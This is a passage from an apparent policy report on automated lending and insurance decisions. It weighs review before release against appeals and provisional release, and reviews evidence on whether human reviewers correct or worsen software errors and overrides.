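The study also found that when the number of mortgage applications nationwide doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders and 7.5 days longer at online ones. Online lenders' refusal rates fell relative to other lenders' in busy periods, so turning more people away does not explain their shorter delays. Their staff specialised in certain tasks, which lenders said made it easier to train new people when volume rose. A firm that holds decisions for review could divide the work the same way without reviewing fewer cases.

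The loan data behind these figures end in 2016, and the economists already expected the difference between the two groups to fade as other lenders adopted the same methods. The 10 days were the advantage that early online lenders had over their rivals, so a lender automating its decisions today is unlikely to save as much time.

### When a wait may protect the borrower

Delay can also help, because borrowers sometimes repay more reliably when the money arrives later. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) examined 11,512 small loans from an online lender in Mexico. The loans were worth about $75 to $150 and ran for 7 to 30 days, at annual rates of up to 478.8%. More than a quarter of them went unpaid.

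The lender approved applications throughout the day but sent out the money in two to four batches a day. Borrowers did not know about the batches, and the times changed from day to day. Someone who just missed a batch waited about 10 hours longer than someone who applied slightly earlier, for reasons unrelated to either borrower. This let the economists separate the effect of waiting from the effect of being the sort of borrower whose application takes longer to process.

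Borrowers who missed a batch were 5.6 percentage points more likely to repay, a 21% fall in defaults. The economists had to infer the batch times from the payment records. They left out loans requested in the first 20 minutes after each cutoff, because those applications tended to be unusually slow. The result changed little when they made this period longer or shorter.

The evidence is weaker for new customers. In an earlier version of the paper, Burlando and colleagues estimate that repayment rose by 5.4 points for first loans and 7.4 points for repeat loans, but the first-loan figure is not statistically significant. The rise was concentrated among married borrowers, especially married women, whose repayment rate went up by 18.3 points. The economists suspect that a night's delay gave people time to change their plans for the money or discuss the loan with a partner, but they could not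 confirm this because they had no data on how borrowers spent the money.

The lender made more profit on the delayed loans. Repayment improved, but the study did not establish whether borrowers benefited overall. Those who repaid avoided a default on their credit record, but some may have missed a chance to use the money well, or taken a second loan elsewhere and ended up deeper in debt. The study could not detect either outcome.

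Some US states impose a different kind of wait on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Customers who have borrowed repeatedly must go through a cooling-off period, often between one and ten days, before they can take out another loan. Kaufman (2013), in *Payday Lending Regulation*, used records of 56 million loans that one lender made in 26 states between 2007 and 2012. He found less repeat borrowing in states with cooling-off periods, measured by whether a customer had a loan outstanding exactly 90 days after taking one out.

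Three states introduced such waiting periods or similar limits while the data were being collected. Repeat borrowing fell by 15 percentage points in South Carolina, 26 in Virginia and 33 in Washington. Each state also changed other rules, so these drops can't be attributed to the wait alone. Virginia, for example, lengthened the minimum loan term, and Washington limited customers to eight loans a year. Lending fell in all three states, and late payment in Virginia rose by nearly 7 percentage points from a base of about 4%. Kaufman could not see the rest of the borrowers' finances, so he could not tell whether borrowing less often left them better off.

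Giving borrowers more time to repay seems to do less. *Time to Repay or Time to Delay?* studied state laws that gave some payday borrowers an extra pay cycle before their first loan fell due. It found that these borrowers behaved much like those with shorter loans, only a few weeks later.

Of these studies, the Mexican one is the most similar to holding a decision for review, because its borrowers had to wait for their money. But they already knew that the lender had approved them, and they could not easily withdraw. An applicant waiting for a review has no offer to reconsider, and she may apply to other lenders in the meantime.

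## Can a right of appeal replace review before release?

Review before release delays every decision, including the correct ones. If a firm instead releases all its decisions immediately and reviews only those that customers appeal, only the customers who appeal have to wait. Appeals can replace review before release only if customers notice wrong decisions and appeal them, and if a later correction can still undo the harm.

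### The case for waiting until someone objects

Suppose 8% of a lender's refusals are wrong. Reviewers who check every refusal would read an average of 12 or 13 files for each error. The error rate is probably higher among refusals that customers appeal, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

Customers also know things that aren't in the file. In the burst-pipe claim, the handler had to work out that photographs were missing, but the customer would only have had to look at the £650 and remember that she had lost two carpets. A stranger's debt on a credit file looks to a reviewer like any other debt, but the applicant knows it isn't hers.

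An appeal can also help other customers if it leads the firm to fix a fault. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes an insurer that refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiotherapy because its system had misread the dates of its own approval. After the clinic disputed the refusal, the insurer paid and corrected the system. But firms can't rely on complaints to reveal every fault. Another insurer found a fault only after the inspectors asked for one of the files, and that fault may have affected 163 further payment requests.

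### Will the customer notice?

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, tested how well people spot wrong credit decisions. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five invented applications, with the applicant's details, the outcome, and an explanation of the algorithm's part in it. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision.

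Two of the decisions were right, and the other three were wrong refusals. In one of these, the algorithm used a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it refused someone who earned £180,000 solely because of past debt collection. In the third, it left out an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt. The third added sources and averages to those factors, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of people who challenged each wrong refusal and the share who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision. Some figures may be off by one percentage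 point because of rounding.

| Explanation | False data | Reliance on one factor | Income left out | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Factors, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned how the algorithm worked were more confident but less accurate overall. They were much worse at spotting bad logic. They were slightly better at spotting false data, unless they also saw the rule. The researchers suggest that a false entry stands out more in a shorter list. They also suspect that people who see the logic check whether the algorithm followed it but forget to ask whether it makes sense. The experiment wasn't designed to test either explanation.

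The result is more favorable to appeals if a wrong decision means one that departs from the lender's own policy on the true facts. By that definition, only the refusal based on a false debt-collection account was clearly wrong, and more than nine in ten people caught it. People challenged the correct refusal only about 6% of the time. The other two refusals were wrong in that they didn't match the researchers' predictions of who would miss a payment, but a real lender might defend them as its policy.

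However, the conditions favoured the participants, who had the true details in front of them, knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers. A real applicant may get only one line of explanation and have to order her own credit file. But she knows her own finances better than a stranger's and has more at stake than the participants did.

Customers can't detect some errors, so they don't appeal against them. A driver whose premium is 6% too high can't tell that from her quote. Few people appeal against an approval, so a right of appeal does little to protect a borrower whose lender approves a loan she can't afford.

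### Will she act?

The best figures on how many people appeal come from US health insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where Americans can buy their own cover. In 2024 these insurers refused about 85 million claims for treatment within their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of those refusals, or about three in every thousand. The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals. Some of the refusals that patients didn't appeal weren't worth contesting, since insurers also refuse duplicate claims. But many people don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey, 51% of insured adults were unsure whether they could appeal to an outside body, and another 9% thought they could not.

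People appeal more often in the Medicare Advantage plans for older people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million full or partial refusals of *prior authorization*, the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient has it. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least in part. Doctors who want to give a treatment have a reason to help with the appeal. Credit card applicants rarely have such help, so they probably appeal less often.

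KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest data, for 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real.

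A lender can estimate how many wrong refusals appeals would correct. In an invented example, a lender refuses 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly. If 2% of those refused appeal, reviewers check 200 files. If half of the appeals succeed, the lender corrects at most 100 of its 800 errors, and fewer if some successful appeals overturn correct refusals. If the lender instead holds all 10,000 refusals for review before release, and reviewers catch half of the errors, it corrects 400.

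At £10 a review, the appeals cost £2,000 and review before release costs £100,000. Each of the 300 extra corrections therefore costs about £327. That is cheap if it prevents a lost house purchase, but expensive for a store card with a £300 limit.

At a 5% spoil rate, however, reviewers would also approve 460 of the 9,200 people the lender was right to refuse. The number of people wrongly refused would halve to 400, but total wrong decisions would rise from 800 to 860.

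The share of errors that appeals correct is the product of three rates:

*share corrected* = *share who notice* × *share of those who appeal* × *share of those who win*

If 80% of wrongly refused applicants notice the error, 20% of those appeal, and 80% of those win, the lender corrects 12.8% of its wrongful refusals. If every appeal succeeded, that would rise only to 16%. Doubling the share who appeal to 40% would instead raise it to 25.6%.

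### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so when insurers reverse four in five of the refusals that people appeal, it does not follow that four in five of all refusals are wrong. One lender might have 800 wrong refusals in 10,000 and another 4,000. If each received 200 appeals and allowed 100 of them, both would have a reversal rate of 50%.

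In 2024, about 9% of all Medicare Advantage refusals were appealed and then reversed by the insurer. Assuming every appeal reached the right result, these figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 9%, if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong given the information the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Reversal rates also vary widely between insurers. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may have made worse first decisions, or it may have been more willing to reconsider them.

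British politicians have disagreed about a similar figure. Since 2011, small firms refused credit by a major UK bank have been able to appeal to the bank itself, in a process overseen by an independent reviewer. A Treasury minister wrote that a 40% reversal rate "shows that the process works", and in June 2014 an MP questioned that interpretation in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2014). The rate isn't enough to show whether the process works, because it excludes firms that were refused and did not appeal.

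To estimate the error rate, someone has to review a random sample of refusals, whether or not the customer objected. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, using prior-authorization refusals from the first week of June 2019. Its coding experts and doctors concluded that 13% of the refusals were for treatment that met Medicare's coverage rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed roughly a quarter of these wrong refusals (3% of all refusals), mostly after appeals. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that somebody appealed, but most wrong refusals were never appealed.

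The estimate has weaknesses. It rests on 33 refusals judged wrong out of 247, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), and official guidance left it unclear whether insurers could apply some of the stricter medical criteria behind those refusals. The insurers' trade body, AHIP, called the report misleading and stressed that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. By those figures, wrong refusals were under 1% of all requests, but appeals still corrected few of them. The results also don't show that review before release would have done better, since insurers' clinical staff were already reviewing requests before refusing them.

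### Taking the complaint outside the firm

A customer who loses an appeal within the firm can sometimes go to an outside body, such as the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. One of its decisions concerns a Mr J, who applied to HSBC for a £20,000 loan in April 2025. The bank refused, citing his credit score. He obtained his credit report, and the credit reference agency said it had no record of anything that would explain the refusal. HSBC rejected his complaint, saying it had combined his application, his record with the bank, and information from credit reference agencies.

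Mr J told the ombudsman that customers had to deal with automated systems without human explanation or support. She did not uphold his complaint. HSBC had given the main reason for its refusal, and she could not make it disclose the details because they were commercially sensitive. The bank had no duty to give him feedback or tell him how to improve his chances. She also could not consider how automated lending affects other people, which she said was a matter for the FCA.

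The ombudsman had to decide whether HSBC had followed the relevant rules and applied them fairly, not whether she would have lent Mr J the money. If a lender breaks its own criteria or treats a customer unfairly, an ombudsman can order it to put that right and pay compensation. But the customer needs some idea of what went wrong, and the words "credit scoring" gave Mr J much less information than any of the four explanations in the FCA experiment. The decision does not discuss his separate right to human intervention under data-protection law.

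Mr J was unusually persistent. He questioned the bank, checked his credit report, complained, went to the ombudsman service, and asked for a second opinion when an investigator there found against him. His deadline to accept or reject the final decision was 9 September, about five months after he applied for the loan.

### Can a later correction undo the harm?

A mistaken refusal of a credit card is usually easy to correct. Suppose a customer wanted to move a £3,000 debt from a card charging 2% a month to one charging no interest. If the lender takes two months to reverse its decision, she pays about £120 in extra interest, which it can refund. She can also apply to another lender in the meantime.

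An appeal can come too late for someone buying a house. If a lender refuses her mortgage because of a debt that belongs to someone else, the seller may accept another offer while she appeals. Even if the lender later approves the loan and refunds the cost of her survey, she can no longer buy that house.

Appeals often take longer than a home seller will wait. For business loans, Lloyds Bank aims to deal with 90% of appeals within 15 days (*Lending appeals*). Santander promises a written answer within 30 days from someone who was not involved in the first decision (*Find your expert*). If mortgage appeals took as long, many buyers would lose the home before winning their appeal.

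Delayed medical treatment can do harm that no payment repairs. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a woman with endometrial cancer whose insurer refused a CT scan that her doctors needed to see how far it had spread. The insurer reversed the refusal on appeal, five weeks after the original request. Another patient still had pain and weakness in the hand five months after a fall, but the insurer would not approve an MRI scan without an X-ray first. The insurer reversed this refusal on appeal too, but the reviewing doctors warned that delay could let muscles and ligaments retract. Both cases count as successes in a reversal rate, which doesn't measure the delay.

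Holding a refusal for review also takes time, but it need not take weeks. KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers took a median of about a day to answer prior-authorization requests in 2025, and less than half a day for urgent ones. A patient who has already been treated is in a better position to appeal, because the dispute is then only about who pays the bill.

### Between a gate and an appeal

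In *provisional release*, the firm immediately tells the customer its proposed decision and the reasons for it, but waits a few days before making the decision final. A lender might tell an applicant that it intends to refuse her application because her credit file includes an unpaid debt of €900, and that she has until Friday to say if this is wrong. The applicant then does the check she is best at, which is comparing the data with what she knows about her own life. A person at the lender opens the file only if she replies.

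A notice of intended refusal does not guarantee review before release, because the refusal takes effect if nobody acts. The notice also fails if the customer reads "we intend to refuse" as a refusal and goes elsewhere. If she replies, the lender needs evidence and not just her word, because she knows from the letter which answer would get her the loan.

Provisional release protects customers best when they keep their existing credit or coverage until the decision is final. In the aerial-photograph case, the insurer could keep the home covered while the owner responded. The insurer would then bear the risk in the meantime, which would give it a reason to answer quickly.

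The firm can also offer a review by a person when it sends the refusal. The customer presses a button to request it and can add a document, but doesn't have to work out what went wrong or write a complaint. The UK scheme for small firms suggests the offer has to be prominent. The Law Society of Scotland's *Loosening the purse strings* reported that both the government and the independent reviewer thought too few businesses knew about the scheme. By then it had handled around 8,000 appeals, of which nearly 40% had succeeded. In a later year the reviewer's organisation dealt with 3,518 appeals, and almost 32% succeeded, according to The Independent's *Small talk as more small companies appeal against rejected applications for credit*.

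Suppose the lender with 10,000 refusals makes this offer, and 40% of the wrongly refused applicants and 15% of the others accept it. Reviewers then open 1,700 files, 320 of which are wrong refusals. If the extra facts from customers raise the catch rate to 75%, reviewers correct 240 of the wrong refusals.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Wrong refusals corrected | Reviews per correction | Right refusals wrongly changed |
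|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 200 | At most 100 | At least 2 | None, if all 100 successes are deserved |
| Second look offered at refusal | 1,700 | 240 | 7 | 69 |
| Hold every refusal | 10,000 | 400 | 25 | 460 |

The result depends heavily on who appeals. If wrongly refused applicants were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, the same 1,700 reviews would include only 136 wrong refusals, and reviewers would correct about 100 of them.

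When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In HealthCare.gov plans, the patient has to request outside review, and in 2024 patients did so for only about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to review first appeals more carefully, which may partly explain their higher reversal rate. But even in Medicare Advantage, the patient or her doctor has to make the first appeal.

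## Do human reviewers correct the system's mistakes?

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. In lending experiments, people who saw the same facts as the software have mostly failed to show that they can do this. Results from real lenders are mixed and seem to depend largely on whether the reviewer knew something the software did not.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To apply that test, a firm has to work out what would have happened without the reviewer, and it can't do that from a log showing only that a clerk opened every file.

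### How selective a reviewer has to be

Suppose a share *e* of the system's proposals are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of those (the catch rate) and wrongly change a share *s* of the right ones (the spoil rate). Review reduces the total number of wrong decisions when

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

which is the same as

*c* / *s* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. If 15% of its proposals are wrong, reviewers reduce the number of errors only if they are more than 5.7 times as likely to change a wrong proposal as a right one. That ratio must exceed 11.5 if 8% are wrong, and 49 if 2% are wrong. Reviewers who correct 60% of wrong proposals and spoil 5% of right ones have a ratio of 12, which is ample when 15% are wrong, barely enough at 8% and far too low at 2%.

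A reviewer who changed proposals at random would have equal catch and spoil rates, and would add more errors than they removed whenever the software was right more than half the time. The formula treats all errors alike, but a lender may not. A lender that considers a wrong refusal three times as harmful as a wrong approval can accept a catch-to-spoil ratio a third as high when reviewing proposed refusals.

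### Bankers who ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, and half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already taken part in a small lending game. Each received 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and could send back any amount from 0 to 300. On average they returned 108. The researchers used these results to train two models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. Its grades favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

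Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Some chose without a model's help. The researchers told the others whether relying on one of the models might lead them to discriminate, then showed them that model's grades. Bankers earned what one of their chosen applicants had repaid, so they had a reason to choose well. The table shows average repayments in points.

| Help given to the banker | Repayment from the applicants chosen | Repayment if the banker had followed the model |
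|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Bankers without a model did about as well as random picking would have, and those with a model did no better. Following the generic model would have earned them 10 more points on each 100-point loan, but they hardly used it. Even when a model graded one applicant two grades above the other, professionals in the two fields chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

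The table probably makes the models look better than they were. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in the conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that they kept back no separate group of applicants for a final test, so the models had learned from the same people the bankers were judging. The advice would probably have been less useful for new applicants.

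The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, and they mostly disregarded both. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's news summary, reports the comparison between the two models without the 55% figure, so a reader might think that the professionals accepted whatever advice they got.

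### What the models did to discrimination

Without a model, the professionals were 4.2 percentage points more likely to select a woman paired with a man than an applicant in a same-sex pair, with other characteristics held equal. An applicant from the other country was 3.5 points less likely to be selected when paired with one from the professional's own. These figures combine both professions. The bankers alone did not discriminate significantly by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income.

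The fair model removed the preference for women, while the generic model shifted choices towards men and against Italians. The two published versions of the study differ on how far the shift towards men went. According to the conference paper, the generic model led to discrimination against women overall. The detailed results in the full report show less gender discrimination when professionals used either model than when they used none, and a bias against women only when male professionals used the generic model.

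The fair model, which ignored nationality, did not reduce discrimination by nationality. German professionals were still less likely to choose Italians. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one. When a lender removes a characteristic from its model, the reviewer can still see it in the file and may act on it.

In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they could judge individual circumstances better than AI but wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Participants' accounts of how much they had relied on the model were unrelated to how often they followed it, so a firm can't find out how often its reviewers follow a model by asking them.

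The experiment is only a partial guide to a review gate. The professionals had to choose between two people, whereas a reviewer at a gate sees a proposed decision that goes out if they agree. A reviewer with a long queue and an "approve" button will probably agree with the software much more than 55% of the time. The participants also saw exactly the facts that the generic model had used, and could not phone an applicant or ask for a payslip, so the experiment shows only that their judgement added very little to the same data.

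### Experiments with the public

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked workers from an online task marketplace to predict risk for loan applicants and for criminal defendants awaiting trial. They varied how participants saw a model's estimate, and almost every version made predictions more accurate than those made without a model.

But in every version, participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the model's. They did not rely on the model more when it performed better, and they used its estimates in racially biased ways. Reviewers who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will have similar catch and spoil rates, so they will fail the test above for any reasonably accurate system. None of the participants were loan officers, so professionals might behave differently.

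A second experiment separated people's estimates of risk from their decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions about bail or government home-improvement loans. In the loan task, seeing a risk score made people less willing to accept a given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a conference talk by Chen, also describes this increase in risk aversion. A lender that shows its reviewers a risk score might therefore refuse more people without deciding to tighten its policy.

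In a newer experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants used eleven facts about each loan applicant, such as income and credit history, to judge whether the applicant was creditworthy. They decided once alone and again after seeing an AI system's advice, so researchers could separate cases where the advice corrected a mistake from cases where it caused one. Participants relied on the system too much, including when its advice came with explanations.

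The bankers used too little of the advice and these participants used too much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposite tendencies that both make decisions worse. A firm can't assume which problem its reviewers have, and making them more sceptical will help only if they were too trusting.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also has some of the best evidence that staff can catch a system's errors, though it concerns child protection, not credit. A US county used software to score the risk in calls to its child-abuse hotline. A technical fault caused it to display wrong scores for some children, which in effect put seeded test cases into the staff's queue. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it.

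The hotline staff had information from the call itself, and the bankers in the Commission's experiment had nothing equivalent. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what working software would have shown, so a staff member could reject a wrong score and still misjudge the danger to the child.

### Real lenders, real loans

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with lenders that used an AI model to assess business borrowers. One group of lenders got a slider that let them adjust the model's output, and the rest did not. The lenders with the slider did better on average, which supports the idea that people can add useful information to a model.

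The slider resembles a review gate because the model produced its answer before the lender could change it. But the lender could make small corrections, whereas a reviewer often has to choose between approving and refusing. People who lend to businesses may also know their borrowers well. A supplier that sells to a shop on credit may hear that the shop has lost its biggest customer, but an underwriter reading a stranger's application for £5,000 has no such source.

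*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, found the opposite for car loans. In an experiment, a lender randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned roughly 10% more profit each, and about 7% fewer of them defaulted. Its advantage was greater on more complex loans.

The economists' two explanations were that people have a limited capacity to analyse complicated cases and that underwriters' interests may differ from the lender's. For example, an underwriter might accept a weak application to stay on good terms with a car dealer. The experiment compared people with software and did not test what happens when a person checks the software's decisions. Still, it is evidence against sending a file to a person just because it is complicated.

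Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which a bank added credit scores to human decisions. The bank lent to small businesses in Colombia, and staff committees decided on the loans using loan officers' information about each borrower. The economists randomly varied whether a committee received a score and, if so, whether the score came at the start or only after the committee had given a first opinion.

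Scores made the committees more productive, left fewer cases for senior managers and made lending more profitable. Committees also worked harder and decided more cases when they knew a score would arrive later, so some of the benefit came from the effort members made before seeing it. Reviewers of automated decisions may also read files more carefully when they know that someone will compare their decisions with another assessment. However, the committees were making the original decisions, and a reviewer approving a finished proposal may feel less responsible for it.

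*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a German case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, draws on interviews with people involved in lending to describe the knowledge that a person can add. German banks commonly use a traffic-light version of the refer band, in which software decides green and red cases immediately and a risk analyst decides yellow ones. Most of these systems use fixed rules, not AI that learns from data.

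One adviser described parents on parental leave who he thought could not get a mortgage. A colleague told him to process the case manually, because the reason for their low income was understandable. The income figure was correct, but a person could see that the drop in income was temporary. This is a good reason for an override, although a similar couple might not have got a mortgage if their adviser had not asked a colleague.

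The institute also found that some staff did not know whether their bank's software used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were. It warns that these staff may accept the software's recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much. The study shows how review can help, but not how often it does, because the institute did not measure how often analysts' decisions were right.

### What customers accept

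Customers may trust a decision more because a person took part, even if that person did not improve it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a large German savings bank advice on investing in personal loans. They followed the advice more closely when they learned that a banker had produced it with an AI system than when it came from AI alone. A further experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, but not the belief that the advice was better.

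If rejected loan applicants react the same way, a letter saying that an employee reviewed the application could discourage appeals even when the reviewer missed the mistake. This is a guess, because the experiment concerned investment advice. But a lender should not treat a fall in complaints as proof that its reviewers are catching errors.

### Nobody sees what refused applicants would have done

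A lender's records show some mistakes by both the software and the reviewers, but they leave out most wrong refusals because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

Even knowing which refused applicants would have repaid would not show which refusals were wrong. In the earlier refer-band example, applicants who score 580 have an 18.2% chance of default, so if the lender refuses 1,000 of them, about 818 would have repaid. The refusals still follow the lender's policy, because lending to the whole group would lose an average of £327 per loan.

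A refusal is wrong under that policy if it rests on false or missing facts, or if the model overestimates the risk for people like this applicant. A reviewer can find a false fact by checking documents, and an auditor can later confirm the finding without repayment data. An overestimate of risk, like a premium set too high, can't be detected from a single file. Detecting it would require repayment data, which the lender doesn't have for the people it refused.

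Overrides provide some of the missing data, but only when reviewers approve applicants whom the software proposed to refuse. Suppose they approve 100 such applicants with a score of 580, and 8 default. About 18 defaults would be expected at that score, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the reviewers evidently noticed something that the score did not reflect. If they instead refuse 100 people whom the software proposed to approve, the lender never learns how many would have repaid.

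A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will refuse an application when in doubt. A manager can trace every bad loan to the person who approved it, but will not find out about a wrong refusal unless the customer complains.

A lender can get the missing data by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. In the same example, lending to 200 people who score 560 would lose about £166,000, and their default rate would still be uncertain by more than 6 percentage points either way. The lender could not include anyone who failed its affordability assessment, so the sample might leave out the people the lender most needs to learn about.

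A cheaper but less reliable method is for the lender to check credit files to see whether people it refused later borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Those who did borrow had to satisfy another lender, so they were probably better risks than those who got no loan.

A lender can avoid part of the problem by testing the review step itself. Where the law allows, it releases the software's proposals unchanged on a randomly chosen half of the held files, while reviewers decide the other half. The lender doesn't need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, because a refusal earns nothing in either half. Suppose each half has 1,000 files. The unreviewed half earns £90,000 and the reviewed half earns £97,000, but the reviews cost £10,000. The reviewers improved the decisions, but after paying for the reviews the lender is £3,000 worse off. This comparison measures the lender's profit and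 doesn't count the applicants the lender wrongly refused.

Researchers often lack one of the comparisons they need to tell whether human reviewers correct a system's mistakes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examines an experiment in which judges decided on bail with or without an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm never decided bail alone, so it is harder to tell whether the judges improved on it. Lenders that already use straight-through processing, in which software decides applications without human review, can make this comparison more easily because they can observe how the software performs by itself.

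### Unequal overrides

Software applies the same cut-off to everyone, though its data may be biased. An override makes an exception for one person, and reviewers may make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others. Discrimination can result from both what lenders call a *low-side override*, which approves someone below the cut-off, and a *high-side override*, which refuses someone above it.

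US bank examiners have treated overrides as a warning sign for many years. The federal agencies' joint fair-lending examination procedures of 2009 list several risk factors, including unclear guidance on when staff may override a credit score, poor records of why they did so, and a relatively high rate of overrides. Examiners use these factors, which don't prove discrimination, to decide where to compare the files of similar applicants who got different results.

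In an invented example, software proposes to refuse 200 applicants from each of two groups, all with scores just below the cut-off. Reviewers approve 30 people from one group and 16 from the other, or 15% and 8%. The software treated the groups identically, so the whole difference came from the human review. If the reviewers had no tendency to favour either group, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 3 times in 100. With 50 applicants per group, the same percentage gap would occur by chance about 27 times in 100, so a small lender could easily have biased reviewers without being able to detect it.

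A gap like this can have an innocent cause, such as more people in one group sending documents that justified an approval. But reviewers may have contributed to that difference if they phoned some applicants to ask for a missing payslip and refused others without asking. An examiner would therefore need to see what reviewers did before an override as well as the reason they recorded for it.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) analyses a design in which the software flags uncertain loan predictions and a lender decides those cases. An override is most likely to help members of under-represented groups when the software has proposed a refusal because it has little data on people like them, and the lender knows more. The most troubling case is an override that turns a proposed approval into a refusal, since an applicant from a protected group can then do worse than without the override. The paper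 is a legal analysis of possible outcomes and does not measure how often each occurs.

A lender could let reviewers change refusals to approvals but not the reverse. Reviewers then could not take approvals away from members of protected groups, although they could still overturn refusals more often for other applicants.

Human discretion can also affect customers through the decisions used to train a model. On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory effects and had trained them on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. She also alleged that it had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan-default rate at each applicant's college, and had automatically refused some people because of their immigration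 status. The settlement required Earnest to improve its governance and testing of models, but no court ruled on the allegations.

If a lender trains its next model on past overrides, the model may learn to copy reviewers' preferences. A bias that appeared in 46 individual decisions could then affect every applicant, and examiners looking for unusual overrides would no longer find any. Training the model on repayments instead avoids copying the reviewers directly. But the lender only has repayment records for applicants it approved, so past decisions still determine what the model can learn.

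### When a person adds something

The same number of overrides can help or harm, depending on why reviewers make them. Suppose 25 of 100 applicants with a score of 580 have had a recent pay rise that their credit files don't show. Those 25 each have a 6% chance of default, compared with about 22% for the other 75. Reviewers who find the pay rises and approve those 25 people earn the lender an average of £160 on each, or £4,000 in total. If reviewers instead approve 25 people because they like the tone of the application, and tone is unrelated to repayment, the lender loses about £8,200.

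This partly explains why the studies disagree. The lenders with a slider and the hotline staff could use information that the software lacked. The bankers in the Commission's experiment had only the facts that the generic model had already used, and they used them less consistently. Their changes were mostly *noise*, meaning differences in judgement unrelated to the case.

Extra knowledge is not enough if the reviewer has a reason to misuse it. A car-loan underwriter may know a good deal about the dealer and use that knowledge to keep the dealer happy. Reviewers also need to spend enough time reading the file, which Cigna's doctors reportedly did not do.

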